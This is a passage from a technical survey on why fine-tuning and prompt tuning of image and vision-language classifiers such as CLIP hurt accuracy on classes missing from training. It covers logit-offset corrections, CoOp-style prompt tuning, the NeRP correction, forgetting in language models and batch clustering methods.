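The last layer could still have lost track of which features belong to which absent class. To check this, Mai and colleagues split the model's probability for an absent class $c$ into two factors. If $S$ is the set of fine-tuned classes, $U$ the set of absent ones and $z$ the logits, then

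$$p_c = \frac{\sum_{k \in U} \exp(z_k)}{\sum_{k \in S \cup U} \exp(z_k)} \times \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{k \in U} \exp(z_k)}.$$

The first factor is the probability that the picture shows any absent class, and the second is the probability that it shows class $c$, given that it shows an absent class. They correspond to the detector and the classifier of a two-step system, but here one softmax computes both. $A_{U\to U}$, the accuracy when only absent classes are possible answers, depends only on the second factor.

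The table divides pictures of absent classes into those the model gets right, those it gets wrong only because a fine-tuned class scores higher (*between-group* errors), and those it would get wrong even if it could choose only among the absent classes (*within-group* errors). The percentages are calculated from the accuracies that Mai and colleagues report. The last dataset, iWildCam, has pictures from wildlife cameras.

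| Dataset | Stage | Right | Between-group errors | Within-group errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | before | 24.2 | 0.4 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet-R | after | 1.7 | 36.2 | 62.1 |
| ImageNet-S | before | 23.4 | 6.2 | 70.4 |
| ImageNet-S | after | 5.3 | 49.9 | 44.8 |
| VTAB, average | before | 57.4 | 7.2 | 35.4 |
| VTAB, average | after | 39.1 | 29.8 | 31.1 |
| Office-Home, average | before | 65.5 | 6.0 | 28.5 |
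| Office-Home, average | after | 22.4 | 51.4 | 26.3 |
| iWildCam | before | 25.9 | 8.0 | 66.1 |
| iWildCam | after | 0.6 | 26.7 | 72.7 |

Within-group errors became rarer on every dataset except iWildCam. When restricted to the absent classes, the ResNet-50 picked the right one for 55% of the ImageNet-S sketches after fine-tuning, compared with 30% before. All of the lost accuracy came from errors in choosing between the two groups.

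### Why training on a subset opens a gap between logits

For a training picture with label $y$, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1$ if $c = y$ and $p_c$ otherwise, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. A training step moves each logit against its slope, so it raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers all the others.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on horses and tigers but not zebras or wolves, and it gives a sketch of a horse probabilities of 0.60 for horse, 0.20 for tiger, 0.15 for zebra and 0.05 for wolf. The training step raises the horse logit in proportion to 0.40 and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. A sketch of a tiger will raise the tiger logit again, but training only lowers the zebra and wolf logits because it includes no sketches of either. The zero-shot methods of 2016 left unseen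 classes out of training, whereas here they are in the softmax and count as wrong answers for every picture.

This pressure also explains why the absent classes keep their order. One step with learning rate $\eta$ on a picture with features $f(x)$ changes the weights of an absent class $c$ by $-\eta\,p_c f(x)$, so each picture moves the weights of all absent classes in the same direction, by different amounts. Mai and colleagues found that these weights moved in very similar directions over the whole of fine-tuning, while those of the fine-tuned classes moved apart. On sketches of absent classes, the logit of the right class and the highest logit among the wrong absent classes both fell, but the difference between them stayed about the same.

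The weight vectors of the fine-tuned classes also grew longer, which raises their logits, but this is only a small part of the problem. When Mai and colleagues gave all classes weight vectors of equal length, absent-class accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home and from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet variants.

Longer training can move the logits further without improving the classifier much. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) compares the logits of a fine-tuned CLIP with those of the original after every pass through the data. The two sets of logits kept moving apart after accuracy on the training classes had levelled off. On classes missing from the fine-tuning data, accuracy changed only gradually, while the mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew.

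### Why features improve for classes the training left out

Mai and colleagues explain the better features with a two-layer linear network, in which a matrix $M$ turns an input $x$ into features $Mx$. One training step on $N$ pictures $x_i$ changes the features of any other picture $x$ by

$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i\,(x_i^\top x),$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the features of picture $i$. The inner product $x_i^\top x$ is large when the two pictures are similar. The features of an absent-class picture therefore move mostly in the direction that helps the training pictures most like it.

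Suppose wolves are an absent class, and a sketch of a wolf has an inner product of 0.9 with a sketch of a dog and 0.1 with a sketch of a teapot. The wolf sketch then gets nine times as much of the dog's correction as of the teapot's. If sketches differ from photographs in the same way for dogs and wolves, for instance by lacking fur texture, a correction that helps with dogs should help with wolves too.

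Mai and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is preliminary. It assumes that a change of style affects similar classes in similar ways and that the network is linear, which real networks are not. The same formula also predicts some harm, because the dog's correction moves its features towards what the last layer classifies as "dog", and the wolf's features move with them. Whether the wolf becomes easier to recognise depends on whether the benefit outweighs this harm.

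The explanation fits what happens when the last layer is frozen, as Tu and colleagues recommend. Freezing it raised ordinary accuracy on Office-Home's absent classes from 22.4% to 43.4%. But Mai and colleagues found that it lowered nearest-mean accuracy on those classes to 69.5%, below the 73.7% of the original features. Training still pushes the absent logits down, and with the last layer frozen, it can do so only by changing the features. Freezing therefore narrows the gap between the groups but loses some of the knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning leaves intact.

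### What one offset recovers

If the damage is a gap between two groups of logits, the 2016 offset should repair it. Mai and colleagues apply the offset by raising the logits of all absent classes. They have no pictures of those classes in the new style to tune the offset on, so they propose two ways of setting it.

The *average logit gap* method computes the offset using only the fine-tuning pictures. For a sketch of a horse, it takes the average logit of the fine-tuned classes other than horse and subtracts the average logit of the absent classes. All of these classes are wrong answers, and the two averages are similar before fine-tuning, so the difference shows how far training has pushed the groups apart. The offset is the mean difference over all the pictures.

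*Pseudo cross-validation* holds out some of the fine-tuned classes, as the 2016 procedure did with seen classes. It then fine-tunes the original model on the rest and finds the offset that balances accuracy on the two groups. It does this three times with different splits, then applies the result to the model fine-tuned on all the available classes.

The table compares both with the method of Tu and colleagues and with the best possible offset, which Mai and colleagues chose using the test pictures to see how much an offset could achieve. The last row shows a model fine-tuned on pictures of every class.

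| Method | ImageNet-R and -S: all | Absent | VTAB: all | Absent | Office-Home: all | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.6 | 23.8 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 43.3 | 3.5 | 62.8 | 39.1 | 53.5 | 22.4 |
| Tu and colleagues | 47.5 | 23.1 | 63.8 | 43.5 | 72.0 | 66.6 |
| Average logit gap | 55.9 | 30.5 | 66.8 | 48.2 | 65.0 | 44.9 |
| Pseudo cross-validation | 57.1 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 63.1 |
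| Best offset | 60.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 | 62.8 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning on all classes | 71.1 | 69.8 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

With the best offset, absent-class accuracy is higher than before fine-tuning on all three benchmarks, and twice as high on the ImageNet variants. An offset could not have done this if fine-tuning had erased what the model had learned about those classes.

Neither practical rule is reliable, however. The average logit gap corrects too little, most clearly on Office-Home, probably because it compares average logits while the classifier compares the highest ones, and the fine-tuned classes' longer weights spread their logits more widely. Pseudo cross-validation works well on the ImageNet variants and Office-Home but corrects far too much on VTAB, where it lowers accuracy on the fine-tuned classes to 47.1% and overall accuracy to below its level before fine-tuning.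 Each rule beats the specialised method on two benchmarks, but the average logit gap loses to it on Office-Home and pseudo cross-validation loses to it on VTAB, so a developer can't rely on either rule to beat it.

Ordinary fine-tuning had a larger area under the seen-unseen curve, which doesn't depend on the choice of offset, than the method of Tu and colleagues: 0.44 against 0.32 on the ImageNet variants, 0.59 against 0.55 on VTAB, and 0.63 against 0.62 on Office-Home. Their method mostly improved the balance between seen and unseen classes, which an offset can do more simply if someone can set it.

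A few labelled pictures of the absent classes would make that easier. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) adds a single offset to the logits of detectors that sort pictures into real and generated ones. These logits shift when the test pictures differ from the training data. The method uses a handful of labelled examples to estimate how each class's logits are distributed, then picks the offset that gives the highest accuracy. In holistic transfer, the developer has no such examples for the absent classes.

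### When fine-tuning does real damage

The results depend on the optimiser and its settings. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for all weights, the area under the curve on Office-Home stayed above that of the original model across a wide range of settings. Adam and other optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight did noticeably worse when the learning rate or the penalty on large weights was too high. When both were small enough, these optimisers performed about as well as stochastic gradient descent.

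The gains also depend on which classes are used for fine-tuning. In the main experiments, these were a random half, so most absent classes had a similar class among them. The gains were smaller when Mai and colleagues fine-tuned only on the 118 dog classes of ImageNet-S, or only on mammals or animals, because features that help with sketches of dogs help less with sketches of trucks. Gains also shrank when there were few fine-tuned classes, especially on Office-Home.

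iWildCam is the clearest counterexample. Its models train on pictures that a camera took before a certain date, and the test pictures come from later. After fine-tuning, accuracy among the absent species alone fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, and the area under the curve fell from 0.156 to 0.130, so no choice of offset could make up the whole loss. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the seasons and animal migration. Even pictures of the same species looked different before and after the date, which means that adapting to the earlier pictures was partly adapting to the wrong thing.

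An offset also can't recover knowledge the model never had. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP got only 11.3% of the absent digits right on a dataset of house numbers. When Tu and colleagues added answers such as "number plate" and "wallpaper" to the list, CLIP chose one of those for 60.6% of the pictures, so it had not learned to treat those pictures as digits. Mai and colleagues left this dataset out.

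### Camera traps and combined experts in 2026

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) have since run a much larger test, on 546 wildlife cameras, in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. They started from BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model trained on pictures of living things. For each camera, they fine-tuned the model on all the labelled pictures so far and tested it on pictures from the next period, which may include species the camera has rarely or never recorded.

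On 20 representative cameras, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. Species missing from the training data explain only part of this drop. Even when the training data covered every period, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original on 214 of the 546 cameras. The two most common species make up about 71% of a camera's pictures on average, so the model gets very few examples of the rest.

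LoRA and *balanced softmax* together raised the average on the 20 cameras to 82.2%. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Balanced softmax multiplies each class's exponential in the training softmax by the number of training pictures for that class. A species with no pictures therefore adds nothing to the softmax's denominator, so training no longer pushes its logit down.

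Jeon and colleagues then added Mai and colleagues' offset for absent and rare species, which improved accuracy further. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models also helped. But they chose the settings that worked best on the test pictures, and they describe choosing settings without future data as an open problem. Two years after the offset was proposed for fine-tuned models, there was still no dependable way to set it in the field.

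A gap can also open between more than two groups. Developers often fine-tune separate copies of CLIP for subjects such as aircraft, textures and satellite pictures, then want one classifier for all the classes. *MED-DSLC* (Zeng, Sridhar and Vasconcelos, 2026) points out that separate training leaves each copy's logits on a different scale, so the group with the largest logits can win even on pictures from another group. In the paper's example, a copy trained on aircraft recognises a fighter jet, but a copy trained on something else gives "military parade" a higher logit. The method learns a separate temperature for each group, which can change the winner because it rescales one group's logits relative to another's. Together with a component that learns to send each picture to the right copy, this raised mean accuracy by 15%.

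### Hidden facts in language models

Language models show a similar pattern. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a model performs worse after new training, it has often lost *task alignment*, the ability to apply what it knows to a task, rather than the knowledge itself. Freezing the bottom layers reduced the drop in performance in four settings.

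*How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (2025) reports that models handling both text and pictures partly regained lost abilities when they were later trained on another skill. It attributes the loss to a shift in which *tokens* (words and word pieces) the models tend to produce. Fine-tuning the whole language model improved the new skills by 31.8 points and lowered other abilities by 23.3. Training only some of the attention layers' weights improved the new skills by 24.9 points and lowered the others by 0.6.

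The experiment in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the one with absent classes. They trained a small language model on facts about invented people, such as their home towns. The answers for people in set A came from one half of the possible answers, and those for people in set B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half, so set A's answers correspond to the absent classes.

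Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the model never saw set A again, and later declined slowly. To explain this, Palit and colleagues use essentially the same formula as Mai and colleagues, in which a training step on one fact moves the internal state of every other fact in proportion to how similar the two are. All questions about home towns look alike, so their states all move together towards the second half of the answers. This shift hides the old facts but barely changes how their states differ from one another.

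The recovery comes from *normalisation*, which rescales each state to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, the part of the state that identifies the individual person therefore shrinks. This helps at first, because that part leads to wrong answers for the new people. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift becomes a hindrance, and training reverses it. Image classifiers in the experiments of Mai and colleagues showed no such recovery within their training runs.

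When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits of the old facts, the collapse disappeared and the slow decline remained. This correction is more detailed than an offset because it has a separate value for each possible answer, and computing it requires the old facts.

They also tested a correction on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. The correction needs no old facts and removes the single direction that accounts for most of the change in each weight matrix. This largely prevented the collapse, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The correction also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the corrected model recalled more old facts than an uncorrected one that knew the new facts equally well.

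Without the correction, recall recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random answers, but never when they were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't undo it. However, the two sets of facts differ in other ways too, and they tested only one pre-trained model.

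Some of the forgetting was real. In the small model, set B kept most of its recall during the collapse because its answers lay in the favoured half. But competition from new facts with the same answers then steadily reduced its recall. Removing the shared shift barely helped, because each fact had drifted in a different direction.

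## Prompt tuning of vision-language models: accuracy on base and new classes

Unlike full fine-tuning, *prompt tuning* doesn't change a model's weights. It learns only a few thousand numbers, which form part of the text that a vision-language model such as CLIP compares with a picture. Even though the weights stay the same, prompt tuning often makes the model worse on *new* classes, which have no labelled examples, as opposed to *base* classes, which have them.

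### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that turn pictures and texts into points in the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures with captions. Each training step raises the cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers the picture's similarity to the other captions in the batch.

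To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer fills a template with each class name, giving text such as "a photo of a zebra", and runs the text encoder on it. The resulting text features are the weights for that class. CLIP scores each class by the cosine between its text features and the picture's features, then applies softmax at a very low temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, if a picture has a cosine of 0.27 to the zebra text and 0.25 to the horse text, the odds are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of zebra over horse.

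### CoOp's gain and loss

The wording of the template affects accuracy. Adding "a type of pet" helps on pictures of pets, but finding good wording takes a lot of trial and error. CoOp, from *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021), replaces the words around the class name with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$ that it learns from labelled pictures using cross-entropy. With four vectors of 512 numbers each, it learns 2,048 numbers, while CLIP has about 150 million.

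All classes share these vectors. Training on horses and tigers therefore also changes the text features for zebra, although the training data has no zebra images for checking whether the change helps.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect on 11 datasets, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite pictures. They split the classes of each dataset into two halves, base and new, trained on 16 pictures per base class, and tested on each half separately. This *base-to-new* test became standard. The table shows accuracy in per cent. CoCoOp is their method.

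| Method | Average: base | New | H | Textures: base | New | ImageNet: base | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untuned | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 | 53.2 | 59.9 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 | 79.4 | 41.2 | 76.5 | 67.9 |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 56.0 | 76.0 | 70.4 |

Compared with untuned CLIP, CoOp was 13 points more accurate on base classes and 11 points less accurate on new ones, so the harmonic mean of the two accuracies (H) was no better. On ImageNet, its accuracy on new classes barely fell, perhaps because prompt vectors that have to work for 500 base classes can't specialise much. The comparison somewhat favours CLIP, because its developers had tuned its prompt templates using all the classes, including the new ones.

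CoCoOp adds a small network that computes a vector from each picture and adds it to the learned vectors. This recovered most of the accuracy lost on new classes, although accuracy on those classes stayed below CLIP's on 7 of the 11 datasets. The extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. A version of CoOp with 60 vectors has nearly as many parameters as CoCoOp, but it reached only 65.3% on new classes on ImageNet.

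Zhou and colleagues argue that a prompt that adapts to each picture depends less on the particular base classes. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) casts doubt on this by showing that accuracy rose on both base and new classes when fixed random noise replaced the picture's features as input to the small network. The noise contains no information about the picture, so something else about the design must have helped.

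### What the standard test leaves out

The base-to-new test allows only base classes as answers for pictures of base classes, and only new classes for pictures of new classes. It therefore measures only the two ceilings, $A_{S\to S}$ and $A_{U\to U}$, and not how often a classifier mistakes a new class for a base one. H in this test combines the two ceilings, so it isn't comparable with H in generalized zero-shot learning. ConSE would score about 60 on AwA2 by this measure, but its H is 1.0 when every class is a possible answer.

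The 2022 paper also tested the models with all classes as possible answers. CLIP got 65.2% of the pictures right, CoOp 65.6% and CoCoOp 69.1%. *DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), by a different group, made this joint test its main one. It also measured how well each model separates base classes from new ones, using the model's highest base-class probability as the score. The last column shows how often a random picture of a base class scores higher than a random picture of a new class, where guessing would give 50%.

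| Method | H, separate answers | Accuracy, all classes as answers | Separation of base from new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untuned | 70.8 | 63.9 | 80.7 |
| CoOp | 72.1 | 65.6 | 75.8 |
| SHIP | 72.3 | 64.5 | 80.7 |
| CoCoOp | 74.7 | 67.7 | 78.7 |
| DeCoOp | 76.1 | 69.7 | 91.6 |

When results are averaged over datasets, methods with a higher H mostly have a higher joint accuracy too, but on a single dataset the method with the higher H can have the lower joint accuracy. On pictures of pets, SHIP, which trains on synthetic features, had a higher H than CLIP (94.4 compared with 92.9) but a lower joint accuracy (86.8% compared with 88.0%). On textures, CoOp's H was 0.1 below CLIP's, but its joint accuracy was 3.6 points higher.

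With all classes as possible answers, CLIP's accuracy on new classes was 65.5% and CoOp's was 57.7%. In the 2022 study, where only new classes were possible answers, the figures were 74.2% and 63.2%. Adding the base classes thus seems to reduce CoOp's accuracy no more than it reduces untuned CLIP's. The comparison is rough because it combines two studies, but it suggests that CoOp loses accuracy mostly by confusing new classes with one another.

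This is very different from the collapse of 2016. One likely reason is that CoOp computes the text features for both groups with the same shared vectors, so it can't easily raise the scores of base classes alone. The new classes are also missing from the training softmax, so training never directly lowers their scores, whereas full fine-tuning does lower the scores of absent classes. Still, CoOp separates the two groups less well than CLIP does, so it can mistake images of base classes for new classes and vice versa.

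### Adding a detector

Zhou and colleagues first tried a two-step system that keeps untuned CLIP's top prediction if it is a new class and otherwise uses CoOp's prediction. This raised accuracy to 68.2% on new classes and 68.0% overall. The system can be more accurate than CLIP on new classes only because CoOp's options still include all the classes, so CoOp sometimes correctly predicts a new class that CLIP missed.

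DeCoOp replaces CLIP with three trained detectors. Each detector treats some of the base classes as new, and every base class is treated as new by at least one detector. Training penalises a detector unless its average entropy is at least 0.4 lower on the remaining base classes than on the ones it treats as new. Training can reach this margin, unlike the similar one in the bias-aware learner.

Each detector has its own classifier, which learns to recognise the base classes and to match CLIP's probabilities on training images that the detector mistakes for new-class images. At test time, the method uses the prediction from the classifier of the detector with the highest score. If all three scores fall below a threshold, it uses untuned CLIP's prediction instead.

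DeCoOp separates the groups far better than CoCoOp but is only two points more accurate overall. Part of that gain may come from better templates, because DeCoOp falls back on a version of CLIP with several templates per class, which alone scores 65.4%. The comparison doesn't include a plain offset, so we don't know whether a simpler correction would have done as well.

### Overfitting, and staying close to CLIP

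The usual explanation for the drop in accuracy on new classes is overfitting. The learned vectors emphasise features that distinguish the base classes from each other, such as those that tell an arrival gate from a cathedral, and these features may not help to recognise a new class such as a wind farm.

Most remedies therefore keep the tuned model close to the original. KgCoOp, from *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), penalises the distance between the tuned text features $f_c$ and those from a hand-written template, $f_c^0$. With a cosine penalty over $C$ classes, the extra term is

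$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \cos(f_c, f_c^0).$$

*Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), a survey, describes two related methods. ProGrad constrains the direction of each training step to prevent forgetting, and PromptSRC adds several regularisation terms and averages prompts from different stages of training. In the base-to-new test, KgCoOp reached an H of 77.0 and PromptSRC reached 80.0. PromptSRC classified 76.1% of pictures of new classes correctly, more than untuned CLIP did, and its accuracy on base classes was 15 points higher than CLIP's.

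Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, argue that a single prompt can't work well for both base and new classes. Cross-entropy moves its text features away from CLIP's, and the penalty pulls them back. They found that the gradients of the two losses in tuned prompts pointed in opposing directions in all eight cases they measured. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradients of the loss terms have to cancel wherever training settles. The strength of the opposition also didn't predict how much their remedy helped.

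One remedy, DMC, trains one prompt for accuracy on base classes and another to stay close to CLIP. A further loss term keeps every mixture of the two accurate on base classes. At test time, DMC mixes the text features of the two prompts, giving those of the base-class prompt a weight of 0.2.

DMC raised H to 77.2 when it started from CoOp, compared with 76.5 for MERGETUNE, a similar method with one prompt. When DMC started from KgCoOp, the gain was only 0.3. On satellite pictures, H varied by about four points between runs with different random seeds, so small differences there mean little.

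In another of their tests, replacing the prompt that stays close to CLIP with CLIP's original text features lowered H by 2.5 points on flowers and 7.4 on satellite pictures. Staying close to CLIP therefore isn't enough on its own. Training on base classes evidently teaches a model something useful for new ones, as Mai and colleagues also found for full fine-tuning.

### Confusions that run in one direction

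Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, argue that overfitting can't explain all the errors on new classes. They noticed that tuned models often mistake class A for class B but rarely B for A. If the only cause were that the two classes look alike, the errors should occur in both directions.

They attribute the imbalance to pre-training, where some classes are much more common than others, so CLIP learns to favour the common ones. Tuning corrects this preference among the base classes by learning the boundaries between them from labelled pictures. The new classes have no labelled pictures, so the preference remains among them.

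To measure it, Tian and colleagues give the model two inputs that should favour no class. The first is a neutral text, such as "a photo of an object", whose features in untuned CLIP they compare with the tuned text features of each class. The second is the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training pictures, a blur that keeps the general style of the dataset but shows no particular object. They compare its features with CLIP's original text features of each class. For two classes $i$ and $j$, the *prior gap* $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the difference between their similarities to the neutral text plus the difference between their similarities to the average picture. If the model had no preference between the two classes, the gap would be close to zero.

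Across datasets, among the 20% of one-directional confusions with the most errors, the gap pointed towards the class that the model wrongly favoured in 79.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### When to flip an answer

Their method, NeRP, uses the gap to correct predictions without retraining. A language model first lists the classes that people or models might confuse with each class. Suppose the tuned model's answer is $i$, and its score exceeds that of a listed class $j$ by the margin $m_{ij}(x)$. NeRP changes the answer to $j$ if

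$$\Sigma_{ij} \ge \tilde{\tau} \quad \text{and} \quad m_{ij}(x) \le \delta.$$

That is, the model generally favours $i$ over $j$ by a wide margin, but this picture gives little reason to choose $i$. If several classes qualify, NeRP picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose wolf and coyote are new classes. The neutral text has a similarity of 0.80 to wolf and 0.77 to coyote, and the average picture has similarities of 0.21 and 0.20, so the gap is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. The thresholds are $\tilde{\tau} = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.01$. If a picture scores 0.265 for wolf and 0.260 for coyote, NeRP changes the answer to coyote. If it scores 0.275 and 0.255, the answer remains wolf.

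For a pair with a large enough gap, the rule works like a small offset, here 0.01, that applies only between those two classes. An ordinary offset can't correct a confusion between two new classes. NeRP also corrects by less than the full gap. Subtracting all 0.04 from the wolf score would have changed the second picture's label too.

To choose the thresholds, Tian and colleagues treat some base classes as new, much as others do to tune an offset. With two groups of base classes and a coarse search, 40% of the flips were errors, but this fell to 20% with five groups and a finer search.

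### What the proof assumes

Tian and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the prior gap is close to the average margin between two new classes over all the pictures in a dataset. If the gap is larger than the possible error $\varepsilon$, it therefore shows which class the model favours. The proof models tuning as a change along a few directions, which mainly affects base classes and hardly moves new ones. It also assumes that, for two easily confused new classes, the margin in untuned CLIP varies little from picture to picture. From this they derive a limit on how often a picture with a large gap has a small margin:

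$$P(m_{ij}(x) \le \delta) \le \frac{\sigma_m^2}{(\tau - \varepsilon - \delta)^2},$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the margin and $\tau$ is the threshold for the gap before a correction for the dataset.

This is a limit on all flips, although they present it as a limit on false flips. It therefore shows that the rule rarely acts, but not that it is usually right when it does. The evidence that it is usually right comes from the measured error rates.

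The assumption that the margin varies little also describes an extreme case. If the margin is large on average and hardly varies, the model scores wolf above coyote for almost every picture, including pictures of coyotes. When a model can tell two classes apart, the margin has to vary a lot, because it should be positive for one class and negative for the other.

CoOp lost 11 points of accuracy on new classes, so the assumption that tuning hardly affects them doesn't fit it. The assumption is more plausible for methods that stay close to CLIP. Tian and colleagues tested NeRP on four later methods: CoCoOp, PromptSRC, MMA and MMRL. The last two add small trainable parts to CLIP.

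### Results on 15 benchmarks

The benchmarks are the 11 base-to-new datasets and four variants of ImageNet. These are the averages over the 11 datasets, again with separate answers for base and new classes:

| Method | Base | New | New, with NeRP | H | H, with NeRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| PromptSRC | 84.3 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
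| MMRL | 85.7 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 |

NeRP helped or made no difference on every dataset, but about half of the average gain comes from the satellite dataset. There, NeRP raised MMRL's accuracy on new classes from 80.2% to 85.2%. On the other ten datasets, the average gain was between 0.4 and 0.7 points. The satellite dataset has few classes, so correcting one common confusion can change the result a lot.

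On the ImageNet variants, which include sketches and other unusual pictures, NeRP raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points. These gains are a little surprising, because the models had trained on labelled pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tuning is supposed to remove the preference for such classes. The change of style may bring that preference back.

NeRP leaves the answers for base classes unchanged, which is possible because the test keeps base and new classes separate. In ordinary use, a developer would need a detector like DeCoOp's to decide which pictures NeRP should correct, and the detector's mistakes would reduce the gain.

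### Which errors each account explains

CoOp is 11 points less accurate than CLIP on new classes. Both have the same pre-trained weights, so the loss must come from tuning. It shrinks or disappears when the method keeps the prompt close to the original, which makes overfitting a better explanation than pre-training.

But overfitting can't explain the errors CLIP makes before any tuning, when it misclassifies about 26% of the pictures of new classes. MMRL is more accurate on new classes but still gets about 23% wrong. Preferences from pre-training could explain some of these errors. NeRP corrects only about one percentage point of them, but a rule this cautious would miss many errors of the same kind. Counting the same confusions before and after tuning would be a more direct test. If Tian and colleagues are right, the one-directional confusions should persist between new classes and fade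 between base classes.

### How new are the new classes?

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in large public collections of captioned pictures. The concepts include class names from all 11 base-to-new datasets. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model detected it in the picture.

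CLIP models' accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time the concept's frequency in the training data grew tenfold. This held even without the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. On a new test of 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet.

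*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern within ImageNet. CLIP classifies 60% to 80% of the images correctly overall, but under 10% in each of more than ten classes, such as the night snake. These counts make it plausible that CLIP favours common classes. The account by Tian and colleagues predicts that the favoured class in each one-directional confusion is the more common one, but the counts don't establish this.

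CLIP's training data is undisclosed, so nobody can count the classes in it, but the unlearning experiment by Kravets and colleagues gives indirect evidence. After CLIP had unlearned the test classes, CoOp's average accuracy on them was 15.3%, compared with 71.4% without unlearning. Even with 16 labelled pictures per class, CoOp reached only 22.0%, while a method that can add more information to the model reached 76.9%. So the pictures contained enough to learn from, but CoOp could make little use of them without what CLIP had learned before. Most "new" classes in these tests are probably closer to absent classes than to unseen ones.

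## Adjusting predictions with a batch of test inputs

Tuned prompts and NeRP classify each picture on its own. But pictures often arrive in batches, such as the photographs on a wildlife camera's memory card. Pictures of the same class tend to have similar features, so if a doubtful picture closely resembles ten others that CLIP confidently labels "zebra", it probably shows a zebra too.

Batch methods use these similarities without changing CLIP's weights. Unlike QFSL, they don't need a pool of pictures known to show only unseen classes. But most of them make an assumption about how common each class is in the batch, and they can do much worse than CLIP alone when that assumption is wrong.

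### One round of clustering

Zanella, Gérin and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Boosting Vision-Language Models with Transduction*, introduced a batch method for CLIP called TransCLIP. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models*, reduced it to its essentials for sound recordings. Their version has three steps, which would work the same way for pictures:

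1. *Start from the text.* Picture $i$ has features $f_i$, and class $c$ has text features $t_c$, all of length 1. The ordinary prediction is the softmax $z^0_{ic} \propto \exp(f_i^\top t_c/\tau)$.
2. *Move the centres.* The centre of each class becomes the average of all the pictures, weighted by their current probabilities for that class and rescaled to length 1:

$$\mu_c = \frac{\sum_i z_{ic} f_i}{\lVert \sum_i z_{ic} f_i \rVert}.$$

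3. *Update the assignments.* The new probabilities combine closeness to the centres with the original prediction:

$$z_{ic} \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\frac{f_i^\top \mu_c}{\tau} + (1-\beta)\ln z^0_{ic}\right).$$

Zhou and Wang give the two parts equal weight ($\beta = 0.5$) and repeat the second and third steps three times.

Suppose the features have only two dimensions, so that an angle describes each one. The text for "horse" points at 0° and the text for "zebra" at 60°, and the temperature is 0.1. The batch has two pictures of horses and two of zebras:

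| Picture | Angle | Probability of zebra, text only | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | −30° | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Horse | −20° | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Zebra | 25° | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Zebra | 40° | 0.85 | 0.93 |

CLIP alone labels the third picture "horse", because 25° is closer to 0° than to 60°. In the second step, the horse centre moves to −10° and the zebra centre to 36°. The third picture is now much closer to the zebra centre, so its label changes to "zebra".

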